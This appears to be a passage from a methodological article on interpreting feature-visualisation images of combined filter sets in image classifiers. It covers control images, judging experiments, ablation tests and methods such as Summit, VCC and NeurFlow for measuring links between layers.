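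The extremes determine $f$ completely if it is constant or a straight line in one variable. A limit on how fast the response can change also narrows the possibilities. In the example, both functions have a slope of 3.33 on their rising part. A maximum slope of 2 would rule out both and restrict the response at 0.5 to between 0.4 and 0.6. A useful limit is rarely available for a real filter, which takes about 150,000 pixel values as input.

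The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, so it does not contradict the 82% in the first human experiment. People's way of reading the images may suit the filters that training usually produces. For every filter they read correctly, there is another possible function with the same maximum and minimum that they would misread. Training may rarely produce such functions, but how often it does is an open question. The argument also applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, since a few high points give little information about the rest of a function, so it is no reason to prefer photographs.

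Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they started gradient ascent from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned in the first steps. People predicted a unit's responses better when the gradient turned less (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score). The straightness of the entire path showed no relation to the human score, so the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

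A slightly extended network can compute a joint objective, so the theorem applies unchanged to combined images. Combining filters also adds ambiguity, because even a correct prediction of the joint objective would not determine each filter's response. With two filters and the scaled sum, a score of 1.2 can come from 0.6 and 0.6, or from 1.0 and 0.2.

### When optimised images agree with one another

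Similar pictures from different methods can look like independent confirmation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues provide the best case for studying this, because each of their concept directions is a weighted combination of filters in a late layer of ResNet-50. They obtained the weights by training a classifier, by subtracting the average responses without the object from those with it, or by matching the weighted feature maps to the object's outline. Other methods combined the classifier with the outline method. The optimised images for a given concept were largely consistent across these methods and across different numbers of training photographs.

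Such agreement shows that the picture does not hinge on one detail of the training procedure. It does not show that the weights represent the intended concept. All the methods learned from the same photographs, in which cars stand on roads and boats float on water, so all of them could pick up the same background. The classifiers that had never seen the concept but still nearly matched the ordinary ones are evidence that this happens. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested each method on photographs in which they had replaced the background with a random one. The table shows the versions that give each filter one weight for all positions, as a target set would:

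| How the weights were found | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy with random backgrounds (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Difference of averages | 82.3% | 53.9% |
| Object outlines | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The classifier and the difference of averages produced nearly indistinguishable visualisations, and both lost most of their advantage over guessing when objects were pasted onto new backgrounds. Part of the loss may come from how artificial these images look. But weights learned from outlines lost much less, which suggests that the background itself matters.

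Where the optimised images did differ, those made with weights from outlines showed less water around the boats, less road under the cars and less grass or hay around the horses. This is some of the best evidence for the defence of optimisation, because the pictures suggested that the classifiers depended on backgrounds and the test with random backgrounds then supported it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the most strongly activating photographs were less effective at exposing such cues, since a photograph of a car on a road looks unremarkable whether or not the classifier relies on the road.

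For "building", many of the directions gave weight to the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps as a check for sky. This was hard to detect in the optimised images and became clear only in maps of where the evidence for each direction came from. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of the images, without independent raters.

Agreement between combined images deserves the same caution. If five random starts lead to the same picture, the optimisation is stable. But all five runs use the same target set and regulariser, and either could have put the same feature into every picture.

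### Which findings carry over to combined images

The finding that photographs explain more than optimised images probably applies to target sets too. People shown the photographs with the highest joint objective would probably predict the set's response to new photographs at least as well as people shown a synthetic picture. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly concludes that, in general, simpler approaches can give people the same intuitions as feature visualisation.

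However, photographs may mislead readers when shown as a sequence across layers, which these experiments did not measure. The photographs that most excite a cat's target set may show whole cats at every layer, even where the filters respond only to fur, so a reader could believe that an early layer already recognises cats. An optimised image with a weak regulariser is less likely to give that impression, because the objective does not reward drawing the rest of the animal. Cropping each photograph to the receptive field would reduce the problem in early layers but do little in late ones.

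Optimising an image for several filters jointly may also take it further from photographs than optimising it for one. Suppose that each filter responds very strongly to 1% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. If the filters were independent, two given filters would both respond very strongly to about 128 photographs (12,800 × 0.01), three to about one, and four almost always to none. Filters in one target set are not independent, since a cat's face can excite several at once, so the true numbers will be higher. But with ten or twenty filters, the optimisation can easily reach a combination of responses that no photograph produces. The layers above have never processed anything like that combination during training, so their response to it would be little evidence of how the network recognises cats. This is an inference, and no study discussed here has counted such cases for a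 target set.

Combining filters could also make an image more trustworthy. A joint objective suppresses a polysemantic filter's second meaning and leaves less room for noise that happens to excite one filter. Whether these benefits outweigh the greater distance from photographs has to be tested, and may depend on the layer and the number of filters.

Readers of a combined-image sequence are almost certainly at greater risk of seeing what they expect than participants in the experiments on hidden filters. Those participants did not know what a filter was supposed to detect, whereas the readers know the class before looking at the first picture. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the part of their study where people rated how well an image matched a given word, because the word gives away what the image should show. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly observe that researchers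 closely examine concept directions that an algorithm finds without labels, but rarely question those they have trained to represent a named concept. When a target set is captioned "Egyptian cat", two dark triangles above a patch of fur will look like ears to anyone who has read the caption.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. So if a combined image suggests that a layer's target set responds to ears, the evidence has to come from how the filters respond to photographs in which the ears are present, absent or covered.

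## Testing a sequence of combined images

Ears in a late combined image may come from the target set for "Egyptian cat", but they may also come from the layer as a whole, the regulariser or one lucky starting image. To help separate these sources, a researcher can make control images with the same procedure, using filters or weights that should carry no information about the class. If the controls also show ears, the ears in the original image are not evidence about the cat's filters. Making a hundred extra MACO images per layer takes about 40 minutes.

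### Controls for the picture

Using several random starts helps separate properties of the target set from accidents of the noise, but only if the figure shows every result. Suppose each start has a 12% chance of producing something that a viewer takes for a cat. The probability that at least one of five starts does so is $1 - 0.88^5$, or 47%, so an author who prints only the best result will often have a cat to show. The figure should also give the value of the joint objective $J$ for each start. If the starts reach similar values but show different things, no single image represents the target set. A start with a much lower value probably got stuck.

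Replacing the target set with an equal number of random filters from the same layer guards against attributing to the class a pattern that any filters in that layer would produce. A late layer of an ImageNet network has many detectors for animal parts, so combining ten random filters can easily produce an eye or some fur. Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, ran into a similar problem with a small network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell. Beyond the sixth of its ten convolutional layers, a few similar patterns dominated most of the single-filter images. Combining the filters most selective for one cell type would probably produce one of those patterns, and combining random filters probably would too.

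One random set is not enough, because it may happen to contain good cat filters. Twenty sets show how much the control images vary. The random filters should also be about as active as the target filters, for instance by having a similar average response to photographs of all classes. Otherwise, the control images may look worse only because their filters hardly respond to anything.

Unlike the target set, even well-matched random filters were not chosen for their importance to a class. Using another class's target set for comparison, chosen by the same ranking, removes this difference. It tests whether the images show something specific to the cat or only what important filters have in common. The cat image only has to show an animal to differ from a "bus" image, but it has to show something particular to Egyptian cats to differ from a "tabby" image. That may be impossible if the two target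 sets are nearly the same.

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) compared classes this way in *Summit*, using single-filter images from InceptionV1. Among the most active filters for tench, a freshwater fish, they found detectors for fingers, hands and people, and most of the tench photographs showed someone holding the fish. They then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous, and found no people detectors. If such detectors were common among active filters in general, they should have appeared for lionfish too.

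Some structure may come from the architecture, because convolution and pooling group neighbouring pixels even before training. This can be checked by giving the network random weights and repeating the whole procedure, including the ranking and calculating each filter's typical maximum $M_k$. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks of this type in 2018 for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) cites their work as showing that such maps can be insensitive to changes in the model.

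Randomising only the layers above the target set, while keeping the same target set, leaves a combined image unchanged because the optimisation does not involve those layers. An informative test has to randomise layers up to and including the target set's own, either all at once or one at a time. New random weights can also make the responses much weaker or stronger, and the optimisation may fail for that reason alone. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer avoids this because it keeps their sizes and changes only their arrangement.

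The last control tests how much of the picture comes from the regulariser. With a smoothness penalty or fixed wave magnitudes, the random-filter images already show this. Methods that use reference photographs need a separate control. VITAL matches an image to the patches that excite its target, so changing the filters normally changes the patches too. To separate the two effects, a researcher can keep the cat's reference patches and swap in random filters. If a cat still appears, it came from the patches. For an image generator, the equivalent control is to keep the generator and its starting inputs and change only the filters.

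Webb and colleagues doubt that a learned prior's contribution matters much, since it may only make the features more realistic. That seems fair for an illustration of one filter, but not for a sequence meant to show at what depth the parts of a cat first appear.

### Checks on the finished image and its filters

Parts of an optimised image may have little effect on the filters, yet a reader can easily mistake them for features. Webb and colleagues developed activation filtering to remove such parts from single-filter images. They pass the finished image through the network, enlarge the target filter's feature map to the size of the image and use it to set the image's brightness. Regions that do not activate the filter go dark. They then run the darkened image through the network again. If the feature map barely changes, the dark regions contributed little to the filter's response.

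For a combined image, one can build the mask from the sum of the scaled feature maps. As an invented example, suppose $J$ is 8.0 for the whole image and 7.4 after the mask removes 70% of its area. If the whiskers were in the removed part, they contributed little, and no one should cite them as something the target set detects. If masks that remove a random 70% instead leave $J$ at about 2.5, the first mask kept the regions that matter.

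The method becomes less precise in deeper layers. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, each response depends on a patch nearly as wide as the image, so a strong response does not show which pixels caused it. Darkening can also create edges that activate early filters. In late layers, it is safer to cover one small square at a time with a neutral colour and record how far each scaled response $r_k$ falls. On a 224-pixel image, this takes 196 forward passes with a grid of 16-pixel squares.

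Next comes a comparison with real photographs of the class. Geirhos and colleagues found that images optimised for class logits activate most of a network quite differently from photographs. For a target set, the corresponding mistake is to accept an image that excites the filters in a combination no cat produces. An average over the filters can hide this. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, a method for tracing groups of filters through a network, instead judge how well an image matches a group by the geometric mean of its scaled responses:

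$$G(x) = \Big(\prod_{k \in S} r_k(x)\Big)^{1/|S|}.$$

The geometric mean, $G$, is close to zero if any filter in the group is inactive. Three filters at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.20, while three filters at 0.6 score 0.60 on both. If a combined image reaches $G = 0.8$ but the highest value among 1,000 cat photographs is 0.3, the optimisation has produced a state in the layer that cat photographs do not. The image may still suggest what each filter detects, but it is a poor guide to how the network represents a cat.

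Nothing so far shows that the network uses the target set. To test this, one can switch the set off by fixing each filter's output at its average, then measure accuracy on photographs not used in the ranking. Accuracy must drop more than it does for random sets of the same size, and more for cats than for other classes. Published ablations have found such drops after switching off small groups of filters in late layers, but early layers may behave differently.

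Ablation can show that the filters matter, but not that they matter for the reason the combined image suggests. Covering the ears in photographs can help test that reason. Suppose this lowers the cat logit by 4.0 when the target set is on, but by only 1.0 when it is off. Then about three quarters of the ears' effect depends on the target set. If the logit falls by 4.0 in both cases, the network gets its information about ears from outside the target set, even if the combined image shows ears clearly.

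### A judging experiment with ten classes

People who do not know the intended classes should judge whether the images look like them. In an invented experiment, a researcher takes one late layer and ten classes, and optimises five images for each class's target set, each from a different start. The researcher then makes another 50 images in the same way, replacing each target set with a random set of the same size. Judges see all 100 images in random order. For each image, they say whether they can name an object in it and then choose one of the ten class names.

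| Images made from | Judges name an object | Judges choose the right class (guessing: 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target sets | 43 of 50 (86%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Random sets, scored against the class they stand in for | 38 of 50 (76%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

The first column of results gives almost no information about the classes. People saw objects in 86% of the target-set images and 76% of the random-filter images, a difference of 10 percentage points that could easily be due to chance (95% interval about −6 to 25). Images from this layer usually show recognisable objects even when the filters are random. A paper that showed only the target-set images could truthfully report the 86%, but readers would not learn the figure for random filters. The only evidence that the images carry information about the class is in the second column, where the gap is 60 points (interval about 42 to 72).

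These intervals treat all 50 images as independent, although the five starts from one target set differ only in their noise. Under that assumption, the interval for the 72% is 58% to 83%. If the five starts for a class always succeeded or failed together, there would be only ten observations, and the interval would widen to roughly 40% to 89%. Adding classes therefore improves the estimate more than adding starts does. One can also compare each target set with its random stand-in, class by class. If there were no real difference between them, the probability that the target set would do better in all ten classes would be at most 1 in 1,024.

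Because every class has equally many images, a judge who answers "dog" every time is right for one image in ten, the same as with pure guessing. But judges who know that the classes are equally common can work by elimination, so the researcher should not tell them how often each class occurs. The difficulty also depends on the choice of classes. Cats, buses and teapots are much easier to tell apart than ten breeds of dog, so a 72% score is hard to interpret without the list of classes.

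Suppose that at an early layer, the judges choose the right class for only 6 of the 50 target-set images, or 12%. The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 24%, which includes both the 10% expected from guessing and twice that rate. The result therefore doesn't show whether these images identify the class. If the share stayed at 12%, excluding 10% from the interval would take about 870 images. The caption should say that the experiment could not distinguish the early images from chance. It should not claim that the layer has no information about the class, since testing that requires a different method, such as linear probes.

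Judges also make mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) treats noisy ratings and the cost of labelling as the two main problems in a related task, where paid crowd workers rate written descriptions of what single units detect. Asking several people reduces the noise. If each judge is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and they err independently, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. *Beyond Top Activations* uses a Bayesian model to combine the ratings.

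It also criticises the usual practice of testing only the inputs that excite a unit most, and proposes a method for choosing more informative inputs. The method reached the same accuracy with about a thirteenth as many inputs. The same criticism applies to using photographs to test a reading of a combined image, such as "this set detects ears". Strong responses to photographs with ears are not enough evidence, so the sample should also include photographs that excite the set moderately or weakly, because many of those may show ears too.

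### Circular evidence

Suppose a researcher ranks 512 filters by how strongly they respond to cat photographs, keeps the top ten and makes an image that excites all ten. The image looks like a cat. This likeness should not count as a second piece of evidence, because the ranking had already established that something in cat photographs excites these filters.

For each photograph of a class, Summit takes the highest value in every feature map and lists the most active filters until they account for 3% of the layer's total. The filters that appear on the most lists represent the class. Photographs of tench usually contain hands, so filters for hands appear on many lists, and the images made for these filters show fingers. Summit concludes that the model uses people detectors to represent tench. This may well be true, but a network that ignored hands when recognising tench would give the same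 lists if it had hand filters for some other purpose. Switching off the hand filters and measuring accuracy on tench would help to show whether the network uses them to recognise the fish.

Five filters, all in two early layers, caused a different problem: they responded strongly to almost any image. One of them detected the frame of the picture. Because these filters had ranked as important for many classes, Hohman and colleagues had to exclude them and rebuild all their graphs. The researchers noticed the problem because they looked at more than a hundred classes, and someone who studied only cats would have no reason to suspect these filters.

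Webb and colleagues took a similar approach to groups of filters. They grouped cell photographs that the network represents similarly, and weighted each filter by how far its median response in the group exceeded its median response over all photographs. They then optimised an image for the weighted sum to represent the group. They made these combined-filter images at the third and ninth convolutional layers. Because of the weights, the images must show something that the filters detect more in that group than elsewhere. Without images for random groups of photographs, one cannot tell how distinctive the result is.

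Ranking the filters also picks up chance differences. If none of the 512 filters truly preferred cats, about 26 would still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate, and the top ten would always look selective on the photographs used to rank them. Scoring the filters again on new photographs corrects this and takes only one forward pass per photograph.

The 60-point gap in the judging experiment is partly circular too, because the researcher used photographs of each class to choose its target set. The gap still shows that the information survived the optimisation in a form people can read, which the method did not guarantee. The ranking also does not show whether the image contains ears or fur, or at which layer the ears appear. Observing such details can suggest hypotheses about the network, which researchers then need to test on photographs.

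### Why a row of images shows no links

The procedure does not test whether the network builds the features shown at one layer from those shown at an earlier one, because the researcher chooses the target sets and optimises the images separately for each layer. A reader who sees eyes at one layer and a face at a later one will naturally conclude that the network assembles the face from the eyes, but the face filters may get their input from filters outside the earlier target set.

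A filter in VGG-16's second-to-last convolutional layer has 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights. If the target set in the layer before it has ten filters, 90 of those weights, or about 2%, apply to those ten filters. These 90 weights may be among the largest or close to zero, and some may be negative, in which case the earlier filters suppress the later one. The two layers' combined images would look the same in all of these cases.

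Recording how strongly the later layer's image excites the earlier target set can rule out some explanations. This check is quick because the image has to pass through the earlier layer anyway. If the face image barely excites the "eye" filters, they are not what makes the face filters respond to it. A strong response proves less, because a face contains eyes whether or not the face filters use the eye filters.

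### Methods that measure links

Before the ReLU, a filter's response is a constant plus a sum of contributions, one from each filter in the layer below. Summit was an early attempt to use these contributions for a whole class. Hohman and colleagues calculate each contribution as a map over the image and take its largest value as the influence of the earlier filter. For every photograph, they record the five strongest influences on each later filter, then count how often each pair of filters occurs. The counts become the links of a graph. A ranking algorithm designed for web pages then selects the most important parts of the graph, which Summit displays with a single-filter image at each point.

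For "white wolf", this graph leads from fur textures, ears and eyes to detectors for faces and bodies. However, the influence measure uses only the largest value, so an earlier filter can rank as influential because of one position even if it suppresses the later filter everywhere else. Hohman and colleagues support the system with examples of what it can reveal, but they do not test the links by removing filters.

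A successor from 2021 links groups of filters instead. It groups filters within a layer that respond in the same places, and a user can activate a group such as "dog face" and follow its effects through later layers. The human evaluation tested whether the groups represented coherent concepts, which doesn't establish whether the links are correct.

VCC, the method of Kowal and colleagues, takes its concepts from photographs. It divides the photographs of a class into segments according to the network's own responses and clusters similar segments at each layer. For each cluster, it finds a direction $v$ in activation space that points from random images towards the segments. A link between an earlier and a later concept then depends on what happens to the later layer when the earlier one moves a little way along $v$. Let $z$ be the earlier layer's response to a segment, $f(z)$ the resulting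 response in the later layer, $q$ the centre of the later concept's cluster and $M$ the set of that concept's segments. The strength of the link is the share of segments for which the step brings the later response closer to $q$:

$$e = \frac{1}{|M|}\,\Big|\Big\{x \in M : -\nabla_z \lVert f(z) - q\rVert \cdot v > 0\Big\}\Big|.$$

If a step towards "wheel" brings 45 of 50 "wheel on the road" segments closer to their centre, the link has a strength of 0.9. The formula counts a tiny movement the same as a large one, so an effect with a strength of 0.9 is consistent but may be small.

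To check their results, Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with different sets of random images and use a t-test to remove links that are not statistically significant. They also weaken one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers and measure the effect on accuracy for 50 ImageNet classes. In two convolutional networks (including VGG-16) and two transformers, weakening a concept reduced accuracy more than weakening a random direction did. This is evidence that the concepts matter for classification, but it does not directly test the links between them.

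Their third check does concern links. For each concept, they average the link strengths along all paths from it to the class, and compare the result with the class logit that the concept's segments produce on their own. The two were positively correlated in VGG-16 and a vision transformer. But every path ends with a link to the class, and those last links alone could produce some correlation even if the links between hidden layers were wrong. A stricter test would remove the earlier concept in a link and measure how the later one changes.

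For the class "tow truck" in VGG-16, the eighth convolutional layer had one concept for wheels and one for asphalt, and both fed into "wheel on the road" in the ninth. In the last convolutional layer, both the truck and its surroundings strongly influenced the class. Across ten random classes, the number of concepts in each of three networks peaked at around 20 between 30% and 40% of the way through the layers, then fell to about two in the final layer. A sequence with one image per layer therefore leaves out the most in the middle layers, where a class may have 20 separate concepts. Analysing all layers took 36 hours on average, compared with 15 minutes for four layers.

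NeurFlow is the most relevant to target sets because it measures links by removing filters. Cao and colleagues cut photographs of a class into patches of different sizes and, for a given filter, list the 50 patches that activate it most. They then switch off a group of filters in the layer below and make the list again. If 20 of the original 50 patches are still on it, the overlap is 0.4. A lower overlap means that the filter's top patches depended more on the group. They look for the group of a given size, usually 16 filters, that leaves the lowest overlap.

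A layer with 512 filters has about $8 \times 10^{29}$ possible groups of 16, far too many to try. NeurFlow therefore scores each earlier filter by integrated gradients and takes the 16 with the largest absolute scores. To test this shortcut, Cao and colleagues took 50 filters from ten classes at several layers of a ResNet-50 and a GoogLeNet. They chose groups of 10, 30 and 50 earlier filters and compared each group with 100 random groups of the same size. On average, the chosen groups had a larger effect on what the later filter responds to most strongly in every layer tested, though a few random groups did slightly better than the chosen one.

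They also tested the scores on random groups of up to 50 filters. For single filters, the correlation between the score and the change in the list of patches was above 0.6 in every layer and almost perfect in some layers of the ResNet-50. The correlation weakened as the groups grew, probably because adding up individual scores doesn't account for how filters duplicate or cancel each other. The scores and the lists come from the same patches, so new photographs would provide a stricter test.

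Further experiments turned filters off and measured the effect on the network's predictions for 50 classes. Removing the chosen filters always reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. In one of GoogLeNet's last layers, removing the chosen filters brought accuracy close to zero, while removing random ones made hardly any difference. Keeping only the chosen filters on preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones.

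Cao and colleagues applied the method to photographs that a ResNet-50 had wrongly labelled "bee". They found groups of filters for pink petals and for green backgrounds. Removing these groups changed the predictions to other classes, while removing random filters had a negligible effect. This goes further than Summit's tench example because an intervention confirmed what the images had suggested, that the network was using something other than the animal.

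### Testing whether one target set feeds the next

The same idea can test a link between two target sets, $S$ in one layer and $S'$ in the next. Using cat photographs that played no part in choosing the filters, one fixes the outputs of $S$ at their averages and measures how much the joint objective of $S'$ falls:

$$D(S \to S') = 1 - \frac{\sum_x J_{S'}(x \text{ with } S \text{ off})}{\sum_x J_{S'}(x)}.$$

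A large drop could simply mean that $S$ contains strong filters that affect the whole next layer. The experiment therefore needs random sets in both layers. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Switched off in the earlier layer | Drop in the later target set | Drop in random sets in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Target set | 40% | 12% |
| Random sets (average of 100) | 4% | 4% |

Here the earlier target set affects the later one far more than random sets do, and far more than it affects other filters, which is good evidence of a specific link between the two sets. If none of the 100 random sets causes a drop as large as 40%, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1%. If the top row had been 40% and 38%, the earlier filters would matter to the whole layer, and the sequence would not be particularly good evidence of how the cat's features build on each other.

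A filter can respond less strongly and still detect the same things, so NeurFlow's overlap is useful alongside the size of the response. If the 50 patches that most activate the later set hardly change when the earlier set is off, the earlier filters affect how strongly the later ones respond but do not determine what they detect. A low overlap means that the later filters now detect something else, and comparing the new patches with the old ones can show what has gone. If the new patches no longer contain eyes, the link between the two sets does concern eyes.

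Even if the target set in layer 5 affects the one in layer 6, which in turn affects the one in layer 7, the influence of layer 5 on layer 7 could still run through other filters in layer 6. To test this, one can switch off the set in layer 5 while holding the set in layer 6 at its normal responses to the same photograph. If the set in layer 7 recovers, the influence runs mainly through the target set in layer 6. If it does not, most of the influence takes another route, which the row of images does not show. A ResNet has even more routes because its shortcut connections carry information past some of the layers.

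Testing a full sequence through VGG-16 requires running the basic experiment on twelve pairs of neighbouring layers. This takes only forward passes on photographs, with no further optimisation. Some of the links will probably fail, and an author can show which ones in the figure, for example by drawing arrows only between images whose target sets passed the test.

### What to publish beside the images

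- The network, its training data and the exact version of its weights.
- The score used to rank the filters, the photographs behind it, and the identity of every filter in every target set, with its score on new photographs.
- The number of filters taken from each layer and the rule that determined it.
- The joint objective, including the value of $M_k$ for each filter and how the researcher measured it.
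- The regulariser, transformations, image size, number of steps and random seeds, together with any reference images or generator, and any setting that differs between layers.
- The images from all starts, each with its $J$, every $r_k$ and the overlap between the filters' feature maps.
- Control images from random sets, other classes and untrained or shuffled weights, printed at the same size as the main images. If the method uses reference images, the result of combining them with random filters.
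- The responses of each target set to photographs of the class, next to its responses to the combined image.
- The judges' instructions, the list of possible answers, the number of judges, and the number of correct answers for each class and layer, with intervals.
- The accuracy on the class and on other classes after ablation of the target set, and after ablation of random sets of the same size.
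- The measured links between neighbouring target sets, or a plain statement that no one has tested them.
- Every class and layer that the researcher tried, including those with unreadable images.
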